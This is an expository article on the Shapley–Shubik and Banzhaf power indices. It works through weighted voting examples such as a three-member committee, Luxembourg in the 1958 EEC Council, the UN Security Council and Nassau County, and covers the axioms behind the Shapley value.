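# Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices, from weighted voting to feature importance

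## Weighted voting, and why weight is not power

In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a fixed threshold. Shareholders vote this way, and so do the member countries of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A power index measures how often a member's support decides the result. The two best known are the Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, and the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 and Lionel Penrose had largely anticipated in 1946. More recently, computer scientists have used both indices to score the inputs of machine-learning models. The indices exist because a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to that member's influence, as an example with a committee of three can show.

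### Players, coalitions and simple games

The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can secure by acting together. A *player* is whatever receives a score, here always a voter. A *coalition* is any set of players, including the empty set and the set of all players. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the term "coalition" because it suggests parties or states that have agreed to act together. In a voting game, a coalition is just the set of people who vote yes on some occasion, whether or not they have spoken to one another.

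A *value function*, written v, gives each coalition S a number v(S). The players and the value function together make up a *cooperative game*. In other applications v(S) might be a sum of money, but for voting two values are enough: v(S) = 1 if the proposal passes when exactly the members of S vote yes, and v(S) = 0 if it fails. Coalitions with value 1 win and the others lose. Such a game is a *simple game* if it meets three conditions:

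- the coalition of all players wins;
- the empty coalition loses;
- adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose.

The last condition means that extra support cannot hurt a bill. The model does not allow abstention, so everyone outside S counts as voting no.

A *weighted voting game* is a simple game in which each player i can be given a weight w<sub>i</sub> of zero or more so that a coalition wins exactly when its weights add up to at least the *quota* q. It is written [q; w<sub>1</sub>, ..., w<sub>n</sub>]. The quota cannot exceed the total weight, or nothing would ever pass, and it is normally more than half the total. Macmillan's *How Weighted Voting Works*, a textbook chapter, shows why with a film society whose adviser has two votes and whose two student members have one each. If two votes were enough, the adviser could approve one film while the students approved another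 for the same evening.

### A committee of three

Suppose a committee has 100 votes, of which A holds 50, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. This game is written [51; 50, 49, 1], and Brodie (2011) calls it a "famous example" in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*. Each member is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 coalitions.

| Coalition S | Total weight | v(S) | Outsiders who could make it win by joining |
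|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | none |
| A | 50 | 0 | B, C |
| B | 49 | 0 | A |
| C | 1 | 0 | A |
| BC | 50 | 0 | A |
| AB | 99 | 1 | already wins |
| AC | 51 | 1 | already wins |
| ABC | 100 | 1 | already wins |

The last column is based on marginal contributions, which both indices average. Player i's *marginal contribution* to a coalition S that does not contain i is v(S with i) − v(S), the change that i makes by joining. In a simple game it is either 0 or 1. When it is 1, S is a *swing* for i, meaning that S loses on its own but wins if i joins. Player A has three swings (B, C and BC), while B and C have one each (A).

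When members declare their support one after another, the *pivot* is the voter whose arrival turns the losing coalition into a winning one. In the order B, C, A, the running total goes 49, 50, 100, so A is the pivot. In the order A, C, B, it reaches 51 at the second step, so C is the pivot. The pivot in any ordering has a swing at the coalition of those who came earlier.

B and C are therefore in the same position. Although B has 49 votes and C has one, B can do nothing that C cannot. Either can pass a proposal with A, but B and C together have only 50 votes and cannot pass one without A, so A has a veto.

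A very small change in the weights can greatly alter the distribution of power. If one vote moves from A to C, the game becomes [51; 49, 49, 2]. B and C now have 51 votes between them, so A loses its veto. Any two members can pass a proposal, so the member with two votes has as much power as the members with 49. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (Brooks, Šarčević and Volić, 2022) uses this example to introduce power indices.

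Still, a heavier voter never has less power than a lighter one in the same game, because replacing the lighter voter with the heavier one raises a coalition's total weight. But voters with very unequal weights can have equal power, and this happens in real parliaments. UPC's *More on weighthed voting games* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, uses the example of the British House of Commons after the May 2010 election, treating each party as a single voter. The Conservatives had 307 seats, Labour 258, the Liberal Democrats 57 and the other parties 28 in total. Either Labour or the Liberal Democrats could give the Conservatives a majority. Without the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats needed each other and some of the small parties. On these numbers, the two had equal power, although Labour had more than four times as many seats.

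A voter can also have many votes and no power. A *null player*, which writers on voting often call a *dummy*, is a voter whose marginal contribution is always zero. In the game [52; 26, 26, 26, 25], from the Macmillan chapter, any two of the first three members reach 52. The fourth member and one other reach only 51, and any two others win without the fourth. The fourth member therefore has no power despite holding 25 of the 103 votes, while in the committee of A, B and C, one vote out of 100 gives as much power as 49.

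### One rule, many sets of weights

These results look less strange once we distinguish the weights from the set of coalitions that win. The film society's game is [3; 2, 1, 1]. If the adviser is A and the students are B and C, the winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. The same coalitions win in [51; 50, 49, 1], so the two are the same simple game. When one of the students graduates, the society raises her weight and adopts [6; 5, 3, 1]. This is still the same game, so her influence doesn't change.

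Weights and a quota give this rule exactly when they satisfy four inequalities. AB and AC must win, so w<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub> ≥ q and w<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>C</sub> ≥ q. A alone and BC must lose, so w<sub>A</sub> < q and w<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>C</sub> < q. The other four coalitions then have the correct outcomes because weights are never negative. Turna and Wormleighton (2026) prove in *A toric approach to social choice theory* that for any weighted game the solutions of such a system fill a cone, apart from some points on its boundary. Multiplying the quota and all the weights by the same positive number gives another description of the same rule, and so does averaging two descriptions.

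Kurz (2012), in *On the inverse power index problem*, counts eight weighted voting games for three voters, treating games that differ only in the voters' names as the same. In three of the eight, two coalitions with no member in common can both win, which is impossible when the quota is more than half the total weight. Every three-member committee with a majority quota therefore follows one of the other five rules, whatever its weights: one member decides alone; two particular members must agree; all three must agree; any two suffice; or one particular member and at least one of the others must agree. The number of games rises to 1,111 for six voters and almost a billion for nine.

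A voting rule can also be equivalent to weighted voting without mentioning weights. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen members, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. Leaving abstentions aside, Turna and Wormleighton represent this rule with a weight of 7 for each permanent member, a weight of 1 for each of the others and a quota of 39. All five permanent members and four others reach exactly 39. Without one permanent member, the remaining fourteen members reach only 38.

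Other simple games cannot be described by weights. The usual example is US federal legislation. Take two coalitions that each contain the president and a bare majority of both the House and the Senate, but not the vice-president, who could break a Senate tie. Both win. Now let them trade a senator for a representative. One coalition loses its Senate majority and the other its House majority, so both lose. If weights described the rule, the coalitions' combined weight would be at least twice the quota before the trade and less than twice the quota after it. This is impossible, because the trade does not change their combined weight.

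The present Council of the European Union is a more extreme case. A proposal passes there if it has the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population, or if no more than three states withhold support. In *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, Ley and Merkert (2026) found eight weighted games that reproduce this rule for 28 members and the populations of 2014, if a coalition must win all eight. Kober and Weltge had proved in 2021 that seven games are not enough, so eight is the minimum. The definitions of marginal contribution, swing and pivot depend only on v, so they apply to this Council unchanged.

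### Luxembourg in the Council of 1958

The standard real example of a null player comes from the Council's predecessor. Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in Rome in March 1957, gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in the Council of ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Where the Treaty required a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, a qualified majority was twelve of the seventeen votes, so the game is [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

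Luxembourg had many votes for its population, but its vote could never change the result. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, points out that it had a quarter of West Germany's votes with 0.57% of its population. Luxembourg had one vote for 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million. A proposal needed twelve votes to pass, so Luxembourg's vote could decide something only if the other countries in favour had exactly eleven. This was impossible because the other countries' weights were 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, which always add up to an even total. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, a blog post, lists all fourteen winning coalitions with the members that each one needs, and Luxembourg is never among them.

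Lowering the quota by one vote would have changed this. Kurz considers the same weights with a quota of eleven. A proposal then passes with the support of all three large countries, or of two of them and any two of the small ones, so Luxembourg has as much power as Belgium or the Netherlands.

A voter can also be null when the other voters' weights are not all even numbers. Leech analysed a group of eight countries that shared one seat on the IMF's executive board and cast their votes as a bloc, assuming that the group settled its position by simple majority. Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, and the threshold was 46,495, so any two of these three could reach it. The five Central American members had 9,301 votes in all, too few to bring even Spain up to the threshold, so all five were null players and the other three had equal power.

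Luxembourg's position apparently went unnoticed in print for a long time. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, credit Brams and Affuso with probably the first academic demonstration of it, in 1976, three years after the first enlargement had replaced the rule.

Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, rightly objects that the textbook version leaves things out. Where the Treaty did not require a Commission proposal, the twelve votes had to come from at least four countries. France, Germany and Italy together had twelve votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. That single swing is enough to make Luxembourg more than a null player. Mayer also notes that every country had a veto until the end of 1965, so for about half of the period the twelve-vote rule was not the one that mattered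 most. And the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) often acted together. If they had settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes as a bloc, the winning coalitions would have been exactly those of the quota of eleven, with Luxembourg again the equal of its two neighbours. Mayer concludes that Luxembourg was no null player in the early Community. That seems right as a matter of influence, but Luxembourg is still a null player in [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1] when the six governments vote independently.

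### What remains to be measured

Leech stresses that no index is needed to show that Luxembourg had no power. A player without swings contributes zero to every coalition, so any average of its contributions is zero. The tie between B and C can also be shown without an index, because the two contribute equally to every coalition that contains neither of them, and equally when each joins a coalition that already includes the other.

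Comparing A with B is harder. A has swings at B, at C and at BC, and B has one at A. A clearly has more power, but how much more depends on how much each swing counts. Mayer writes both indices in one form:

power of player i = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of p(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The p(S) are probabilities that add up to 1. The voting rule determines everything inside the square brackets but not p(S), so we still have to choose which coalitions to average swings over and how much each should count. For example, A's swing at BC, where both other voters are already in favour, could count for more than, less than or the same as its swing at B alone.

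## Orderings and coin tosses, 1946 to 1954

The simplest choice is to count every swing equally. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, did this in 1946 by supposing that all the other voters toss coins, so that each votes yes or no with probability one half, whatever the rest do. With n voters, there are 2<sup>n−1</sup> coalitions of the others, all equally likely, so p(S) = 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>. In the committee [51; 50, 49, 1], A has a swing at three of the four coalitions of the others, so A's vote decides the result with probability 3/4. For B and C, the probability is 1/4 each.

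Penrose arrived at this number slightly differently. *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject by Felsenthal and Machover (2004), quotes his original definition, in which a voter's power is the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Penrose added, without proof, that this is half the chance of being decisive. To prove this, let d be the probability that a voter's vote decides the result. When it does, the voter is certain to be on the winning side. Otherwise the other voters have already settled the result, and the voter's own coin agrees with it half the time. The chance of being on the winning side is therefore d + (1 − d)/2, which equals 1/2 + d/2. In the committee, this chance is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B and C. In a short book of 1952, Penrose doubled his measure, which made it equal to d, later known as the Banzhaf value.

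Penrose conceded that treating votes as coin tosses does not match the facts as people usually understand them. In the book, he defended the assumption by arguing that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. This defence is fair if someone has to choose a voting rule before knowing what will come to a vote, but weak for forecasting a particular vote, when parties and alliances are already known.

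### The square-root law

Now suppose that everyone has one vote and the majority decides. Let the number of voters be odd, n = 2m + 1. A voter is decisive only if the other 2m voters split evenly, m against m. They can vote in 2<sup>2m</sup> equally likely ways, of which (2m)!/(m! × m!) are ties, so

d = (2m)! / (m! × m! × 2<sup>2m</sup>)

Stirling's formula gives a good approximation to large factorials: m! ≈ √(2πm) × (m/e)<sup>m</sup>. With this, the numerator becomes √(4πm) × (2m/e)<sup>2m</sup> and the denominator becomes 2πm × (m/e)<sup>2m</sup> × 2<sup>2m</sup>. The large powers cancel, which leaves √(4πm)/(2πm), or

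d ≈ 1/√(πm)

With 101 voters, m is 50 and the chance of breaking a tie is about 0.080. With 10,001 voters, m is 5,000 and the chance is about 0.008. Making the electorate about a hundred times as large reduces each voter's power only to about a tenth. Under coin-toss voting, a voter's power is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, a result known as the square-root law.

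The United Nations had just been founded, and Penrose wanted to apply the law to a world assembly in which each nation's representative would follow the majority at home. Citizens of large nations would have less chance of swinging their own representative, so Penrose proposed that a nation's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters.

The square root also explains why small, disciplined groups can be surprisingly strong. Penrose calculated the power of a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together, among "indifferent" voters, who toss coins. With 10,000 indifferent voters, the difference between their yes and no votes has a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 votes. A bloc of 100 therefore decides the result about 68% of the time and is on the winning side about 84% of the time, although it has about 1% of the votes.

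Penrose's 1952 book also contains a result that seems to conflict with the committee and Luxembourg examples. If the quota is half the total weight, and there are many voters who each hold a small part of that weight, the ratio between two voters' powers should come close to the ratio between their weights. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Penrose's proof was faulty because its conditions were too weak, but they add that the result holds in a wide variety of cases. Their history includes an example from 1787, when Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention, feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover found that in this game, [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1], each state's power on Penrose's measure would have been almost exactly proportional to its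 number of members.

Few people took up Penrose's work. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the Cold War ended the hopes for world government that had made the problem seem urgent. They found hardly any mention of Penrose in the main literature on voting power before the late 1990s. Work on the subject resumed in 1954, this time in game theory, with a different way of weighting the swings.

### Shapley's value

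According to Roth's *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, Lloyd Shapley proposed in a 1953 paper that one might put a number on the value of playing a game. Shapley did not start from voting, and the game could be about anything a group can produce and share, such as money.

A later example from Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, shows how the calculation works. A landlord owns a cornfield, and some peasants own no land. Suppose that there are two peasants, and that the crop is worth 6 with one labourer and 9 with two. The landlord does not work, and neither the landlord alone nor the peasants alone can produce anything. The three arrive in random order, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. The landlord adds nothing by arriving first, 6 by arriving second and 9 by arriving third. These positions are equally likely, so the landlord's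 value is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5. That leaves 4 for the peasants, who are interchangeable and so get 2 each.

In general, a player's *Shapley value* is the player's marginal contribution averaged over all orderings of the players. There are n! orderings of n players. If P is the set of players who come before i in an ordering, then

value of i = (1/n!) × sum, over all orderings, of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

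Many orderings repeat the same calculation, because i's contribution depends on who came earlier and not on the order in which they came. Take a coalition S of s players that does not include i. Its members can come first in s! different orders, and the players who come after i can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. The coalition S is therefore what i finds on arrival in s! × (n − s − 1)! of the n! orderings. Grouping the orderings in this way gives the second form of the value:

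value of i = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

This has the same form as the general formula for a power index, with p(S) = s! × (n − s − 1)!/n!. Player i is equally likely to take any position in the ordering, so each coalition size from 0 to n − 1 gets a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three players, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other players each have a weight of 1/3, and the two one-member coalitions each have 1/6. Penrose's coin tosses give each of the four coalitions a weight of 1/4.

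### Four conditions with a single solution

Shapley's main argument for averaging over orderings was a theorem that no other way of scoring players meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. The usual modern version has four axioms.

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(all players) − v(no players).
- *Symmetry*: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same score.
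- *Null player*: a player whose marginal contribution is always zero gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if we add two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's score in the new game is the sum of the player's scores in the two old ones.

Shapley's original list had three axioms, which Sobolev sets out in *Shapley value*. One axiom combined efficiency and the null-player condition by requiring that if the players outside a coalition T never make a difference, the scores of T's members add up to v(T). Taking T to be the set of all players gives efficiency. Adding a null player to T does not change the total, so the null player's score must be zero.

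The Shapley value meets the four conditions. In any ordering, the contributions take the total from v(no players) to v(all players), so they add up to the difference, and so do the players' averages over all orderings. A null player adds nothing in any ordering. Players with equal contributions have equal averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The harder part is to show that no other way of scoring players meets the conditions. The proof breaks every game into very simple ones. For any coalition T with at least one member, the *unanimity game* u(T) gives the value 1 to each coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to every other coalition. The conditions determine its scores. Players outside T never change a coalition's value, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable and their scores add up to 1, so if T has t members, each must get 1/t. If we multiply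 the game by a number c, the same reasoning gives each member c/t.

Any game v with v(no players) = 0 can be written as a sum of multiples of unanimity games. The calculation starts with single players and works up to larger coalitions. The multiple for T, written c(T), is v(T) minus the multiples already found for the smaller coalitions inside T, so the multiples for all the coalitions inside S, including S itself, add up to v(S). No other choice of multiples works. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) and *The Shapley value*, lecture notes from Paris Dauphine University, reach the same conclusion by algebra. A game on n players is a list of 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition. There are exactly 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 unanimity games, and none of them is a combination of the others.

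Additivity then finishes the proof. A player's score in v has to be the sum of the player's scores in the pieces:

score of i = sum, over all coalitions T that contain i, of c(T)/t

The right-hand side depends only on v, so any two methods that meet the four conditions give the same scores in every game. The Shapley value meets these conditions, so it is the only method that does.

For the committee, single members have no value on their own, so their multiples are zero. The multiples for AB and AC are both 1, and the multiple for BC is 0. The multiple for ABC is v(ABC) − 1 − 1 = −1, because ABC contains both AB and AC and would otherwise have the value 2. The game is therefore u(AB) + u(AC) − u(ABC).

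| Piece | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(AB) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| u(AC) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −u(ABC) | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley proved the theorem for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose value by merging. The negative piece, −u(ABC), is not superadditive, because three players who are worth nothing apart are worth −1 together. But we can move it to the other side of the equation and write v + u(ABC) = u(AB) + u(AC). All the games are then superadditive, and additivity gives the same scores.

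### How much each condition contributes

All four conditions are needed to rule out other methods. Penrose's measure meets all of them except efficiency, because the committee's scores of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 5/4 rather than 1. Without the null-player condition, we could give everyone 1/n, and Luxembourg would have had a sixth of the power in the Council of 1958. Without symmetry, we could use one fixed ordering, and the order A, B, C would give all the power in the committee to B. Without additivity, we could divide the total equally among the players who are not null, and A would get no more than C.

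Additivity is the least obvious of the four. Narahari defends a version of it with the toss in a cricket match. One game describes what the players can earn if their team wins the toss, and another what they can earn if it loses. A player's value before the toss should be the average of the values in the two games, weighted by the probabilities of winning and losing the toss. The Dauphine notes accept this kind of argument for expected payoffs and for separate services whose costs people share. They object that in other cases the axiom assumes that the two games do not affect each other. People who play both at once may behave in ways we would not expect from either game alone.

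The objection matters less because the value can also be derived without additivity. *The Shapley value* gives two later theorems that do this. H. P. Young showed in 1985 that one can replace additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Roger Myerson's 1977 condition requires that, for any two players, the first lose as much if the second leaves the game as the second would lose if the first left. In the committee, if B leaves, A and C have to agree on everything and A's score falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 1/6. If A leaves, nothing can pass and B loses its whole score, which is also 1/6.

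### From a value to a voting index

Shapley and Shubik applied the value to voting in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). With the designers of legislatures in mind, they warned that the mathematical structure of a voting system can conceal a bias nobody intended, and that the people who revise the system can rarely foresee the effects except in rough terms.

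Restricting the value to voting makes it much easier to describe, because every ordering contains exactly one pivot, whose arrival adds 1 while all the others add 0. A voter's Shapley value is therefore the share of orderings in which that voter is the pivot. This share is called the *Shapley–Shubik index*. In the committee, B is the pivot in the order A, B, C, and C is the pivot in the order A, C, B. A is the pivot in the other four orders. The index is therefore 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, the same numbers as before.

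Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, explains the index as a voter's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition, one that would lose if any member left. This is correct when everyone has one vote, because the pivot always brings the total exactly to the quota. It can be wrong when weights are unequal. In the order B, C, A, the pivot A completes a coalition of all three, which could still win without B or without C.

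A shareholder's index can differ widely from its share of the votes. Suppose one investor holds 400 of a company's 1,000 shares, 600 small investors hold one each, and a proposal needs 501 votes. The large investor is the pivot when between 101 and 500 small investors come before it. That is 400 of the 601 equally likely positions, so its index is 400/601, or about 0.67, although it holds 40% of the shares.

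A second large investor changes this. Shapley and Shubik remark that when there are two large interests of equal size, the small holders have more power per share than the large ones. Suppose two investors hold 400 shares each and 200 small investors hold one each. A small investor is the pivot only when exactly one large investor and 100 small ones have come earlier, so the 101st small investor has to arrive between the two large ones. This happens in about half of the orderings. The small investors together therefore have about half the power with a fifth of the shares, and the two large ones have about a quarter each. Shapley and Shubik thought this situation would be highly unstable, presumably because the large holders would gain so much by combining.

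### Power as a share of a prize

The index always adds up to 1, which is connected to how Shapley and Shubik understood power. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two ideas of power. *I-power*, which Penrose measured, is a voter's influence over whether proposals pass. *P-power* is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides. They place the Shapley–Shubik index with P-power, and quote Shapley's remark that in voting "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

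The prize is easy to see in one of Shapley's economic games, which has the same structure as the committee of three. One player owns a right glove and two others own a left glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. A coalition is worth a dollar if it includes the owner of the right glove and at least one of the others, just as a coalition in the committee wins if it includes A and at least one of B and C. The Shapley value is about 0.667 for the owner of the right glove and about 0.167 for each of the others. In a competitive market the left gloves would sell for nothing, because there is one too many of them. The Shapley value gives their owners some credit for bargaining power, which seems a reasonable way to divide a dollar.

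In many votes, however, there is nothing to divide. A decision to build a road or impose sanctions affects those who voted against it as well as those who voted for it. Felsenthal and Machover regard this as the most serious objection to treating all voting power as P-power. They also point out that members cannot enforce agreements bargained before a secret ballot, although the concept of voting power should still apply there.

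They also object that the index's total is fixed. In a committee of three equal members, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each member 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity. On Penrose's measure, a member's chance of deciding the result falls from 1/2 under majority rule to 1/4 under unanimity. The Shapley–Shubik index does not reflect this fall because it measures only how power is distributed. This matters when asking whether a member can expect to affect decisions at all, but not when asking how a party's share of ministries should compare with its partners' shares.

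In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) argue that the index does not depend on any particular story about bargaining. They dispute the familiar justification that the orderings represent real politics, with members coming to support a bill one after another. Shapley's 1967 paper supports them, since it introduces the random order as a convenient form for calculation and then appeals to the axioms.

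The axioms give less support in voting than Shapley and Shubik thought. The two men claimed that any other scheme for assigning power in a committee system would lead to "logical inconsistency", and cited the 1953 proof. Felsenthal and Machover call the claim false, because the proof adds games together and the sum of two voting games is not always a voting game.

### The Security Council

Shapley used the United Nations Security Council as an early example of applying the index to a rule with vetoes. The fifteen members can arrive in 15! orders, more than a trillion, which is too many to list. But the present rule requires nine votes and gives five members a veto, which makes the elected members' pivots easy to count.

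An elected member is the pivot only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members have come earlier. With fewer than three, the pivot's arrival would not bring the total to nine. With more, the resolution would already have passed. There are 84 ways to choose three members from nine. In each case the eight earlier members can arrive in 8! orders and the six later ones in 6! orders, so the index of an elected member is

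84 × 8! × 6!/15! = 84/45,045 = 4/2145

or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have 40/2145. The permanent members share the rest equally, so each has (2145 − 40)/(5 × 2145) = 421/2145, or about 0.196. A permanent member has about 105 times the power of an elected one, and the five together have 98.1% of the total. The weights of 7 and 1 that describe the same rule would suggest a ratio of only seven to one.

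When Shapley and Shubik wrote, the Council had eleven members and a resolution needed seven votes, again including all five permanent members. The same method gives each of the six elected members 1/462, which leaves 98.7% for the permanent five. By this measure, the enlargement to fifteen members in 1965 took very little power from the permanent members as a group.

These figures assume that a permanent member either votes yes or blocks the resolution. In practice, permanent members often abstain, which neither blocks a resolution nor counts towards the nine votes it needs. Felsenthal and Machover criticise Shapley for treating the Council as a simple game when abstention has its own effect. Their objection about prizes also applies here. A permanent member's 421/2145 would be a reasonable forecast of its share if the Council met to divide a sum of money, but a resolution on sanctions or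 peacekeeping gives the winning side no money to divide.

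## Banzhaf's count of swings in courts and councils, 1965 to 2026

John Banzhaf arrived at Penrose's measure independently in 1965, while writing about local government. The US Supreme Court had recently begun to require legislative districts to have roughly equal populations, a principle known as "one person, one vote". Some county boards represented towns of very different sizes and hoped to comply by giving members from larger towns more votes. In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, Banzhaf argued that giving members votes in proportion to population need not give them power in the same proportion.

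The best-known example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, just east of New York City. *Designing Mathematical Models to Describe One-Person, One-Vote Compliance by Unique Governmental Structures* (Charo, 1985) includes Banzhaf's figures for 1964. Hempstead, with more than half the county's people, had two supervisors.

| Supervisor for | Population (1960) | Votes | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
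| Hempstead (first) | 728,625 (whole town) | 31 | 16 |
| Hempstead (second) | as above | 31 | 16 |
| Oyster Bay | 285,545 | 28 | 16 |
| North Hempstead | 213,225 | 21 | 0 |
| Long Beach | 25,654 | 2 | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 22,752 | 2 | 0 |

The table has 115 votes, so a majority would be 58. Any two of the first three supervisors reach it, but one of them with all three others has at most 56. On this count North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove were null players, although a fifth of the county's people lived there.

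### Counts, probabilities and shares

Three different numbers go by Banzhaf's name. The first is the *raw count* of a voter's swings, as in the table. Dividing it by 2<sup>n−1</sup> gives the *Banzhaf value*, which is Penrose's chance of deciding the result. The same average makes sense in any cooperative game:

Banzhaf value of i = (1/2<sup>n−1</sup>) × sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

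Dividing a voter's raw count by the total for all voters gives the *normalised Banzhaf index*, whose values add up to 1 across all voters. The three numbers for the committee [51; 50, 49, 1] are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Normalised index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The 3/4 is a probability, but the 3/5 means only that A has three of the committee's five swings.

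Published counts can differ by a factor of two. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, counts the complete voting combinations in which a voter could change the result by switching sides. A voter who can do this by switching from no to yes can also do it by switching back, so each swing counts twice. The committee's counts would then be 6, 2 and 2, out of eight combinations. The probabilities and shares stay the same.

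Normalising hides changes in the total number of swings. Lowering the quota of the 1958 Council, [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], from twelve to eleven shows how misleading this can be.

| Country | Value, quota 12 | Share, quota 12 | Value, quota 11 | Share, quota 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 10/32 | 23.8% | 12/32 | 22.2% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 6/32 | 14.3% | 6/32 | 11.1% |
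| Luxembourg | 0 | 0% | 6/32 | 11.1% |

With the lower quota, France decides the result more often than before and Belgium just as often, yet both countries' normalised indices fall because Luxembourg now has swings, which increase the total. Anyone who read the shares as amounts of influence would conclude that five countries had lost influence, when three had gained it and two had kept the same amount.

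The American sociologist James Coleman arrived at the same count in 1971 but divided it differently. His *power of a collectivity to act* is the proportion of all coalitions that win. A member's *power to prevent action* is the member's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, and the *power to initiate action* is the same swings divided by the number of losing coalitions. Three of the committee's eight coalitions win, so its power to act is 3/8. A's power to prevent action is 3/3 = 1, because A has a veto, but its power to initiate action is only 3/5, because A cannot pass anything alone. The second figure matches A's normalised index only because the committee happens to have five losing coalitions and five swings. B and C each have a power to prevent action of 1/3 and a power to initiate action of 1/5.

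### The Security Council again

The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are much less dominant on Banzhaf's count than under the Shapley–Shubik index. A permanent member has a swing when the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members are in favour. Of the 1,024 possible sets of elected members, 176 have fewer than four members, so each permanent member has 848 swings. An elected member has 84 swings, in the same coalitions as in the Shapley–Shubik calculation.

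The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have 848 swings each and the ten elected members have 84 each, for a total of 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. The permanent members therefore have 4,240/5,080, or 83.5%, of normalised Banzhaf power, compared with 98.1% of Shapley–Shubik power. A permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one on the Banzhaf index and 105 times on the Shapley–Shubik index.

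Much of the gap comes from large coalitions. A permanent member has a swing even when all fourteen other members are in favour. This is one of the 848 swings in Banzhaf's count, but the Shapley–Shubik index gives it a weight of 1/15, about a third of a permanent member's 0.196. Elected members get nothing from such coalitions, because their swings all occur when exactly eight others are in favour.

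The two indices also differ on how much the enlargement of 1965 reduced the permanent members' power. In the old Council of eleven, a permanent member had 57 swings and an elected one had 5, so the five permanent members together had 90.5% of normalised Banzhaf power. Enlargement reduced their share by seven percentage points on this measure, but by less than one on the Shapley–Shubik index.

A permanent member of the Security Council has a Banzhaf value of 848/16,384, which means its vote decides the result with a probability of about 5%. For an elected member, the probability is about 0.5%. Only 2.6% of all coalitions win. On Coleman's measures, a permanent member's power to prevent action is 1, the maximum, while its power to initiate action is below 0.03.

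### The New York courts

Banzhaf's argument quickly became law in New York. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals considered weighted voting plans for Washington and Saratoga counties. Washington's board wanted to give each town one vote for every 279 residents. The court cited Banzhaf and held that a member's mathematical chance of casting a decisive vote must be roughly proportional to the population the member represents. A plan would therefore be invalid if it gave 60% of the votes to a member representing 60% of the people, because that member would have all the power under majority rule. A plan would also be invalid if a member representing 5% of the people could never cast a decisive vote.

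The majority thought that nobody could check such plans by inspection, and required the counties to prove their case with computer analyses. Judge Breitel and two others dissented. They saw no evidence that the plans were unfair and objected to making the counties prove otherwise. They also warned that the alternatives could be worse, since a county would need either a very large board or districts that merged small towns with bigger neighbours.

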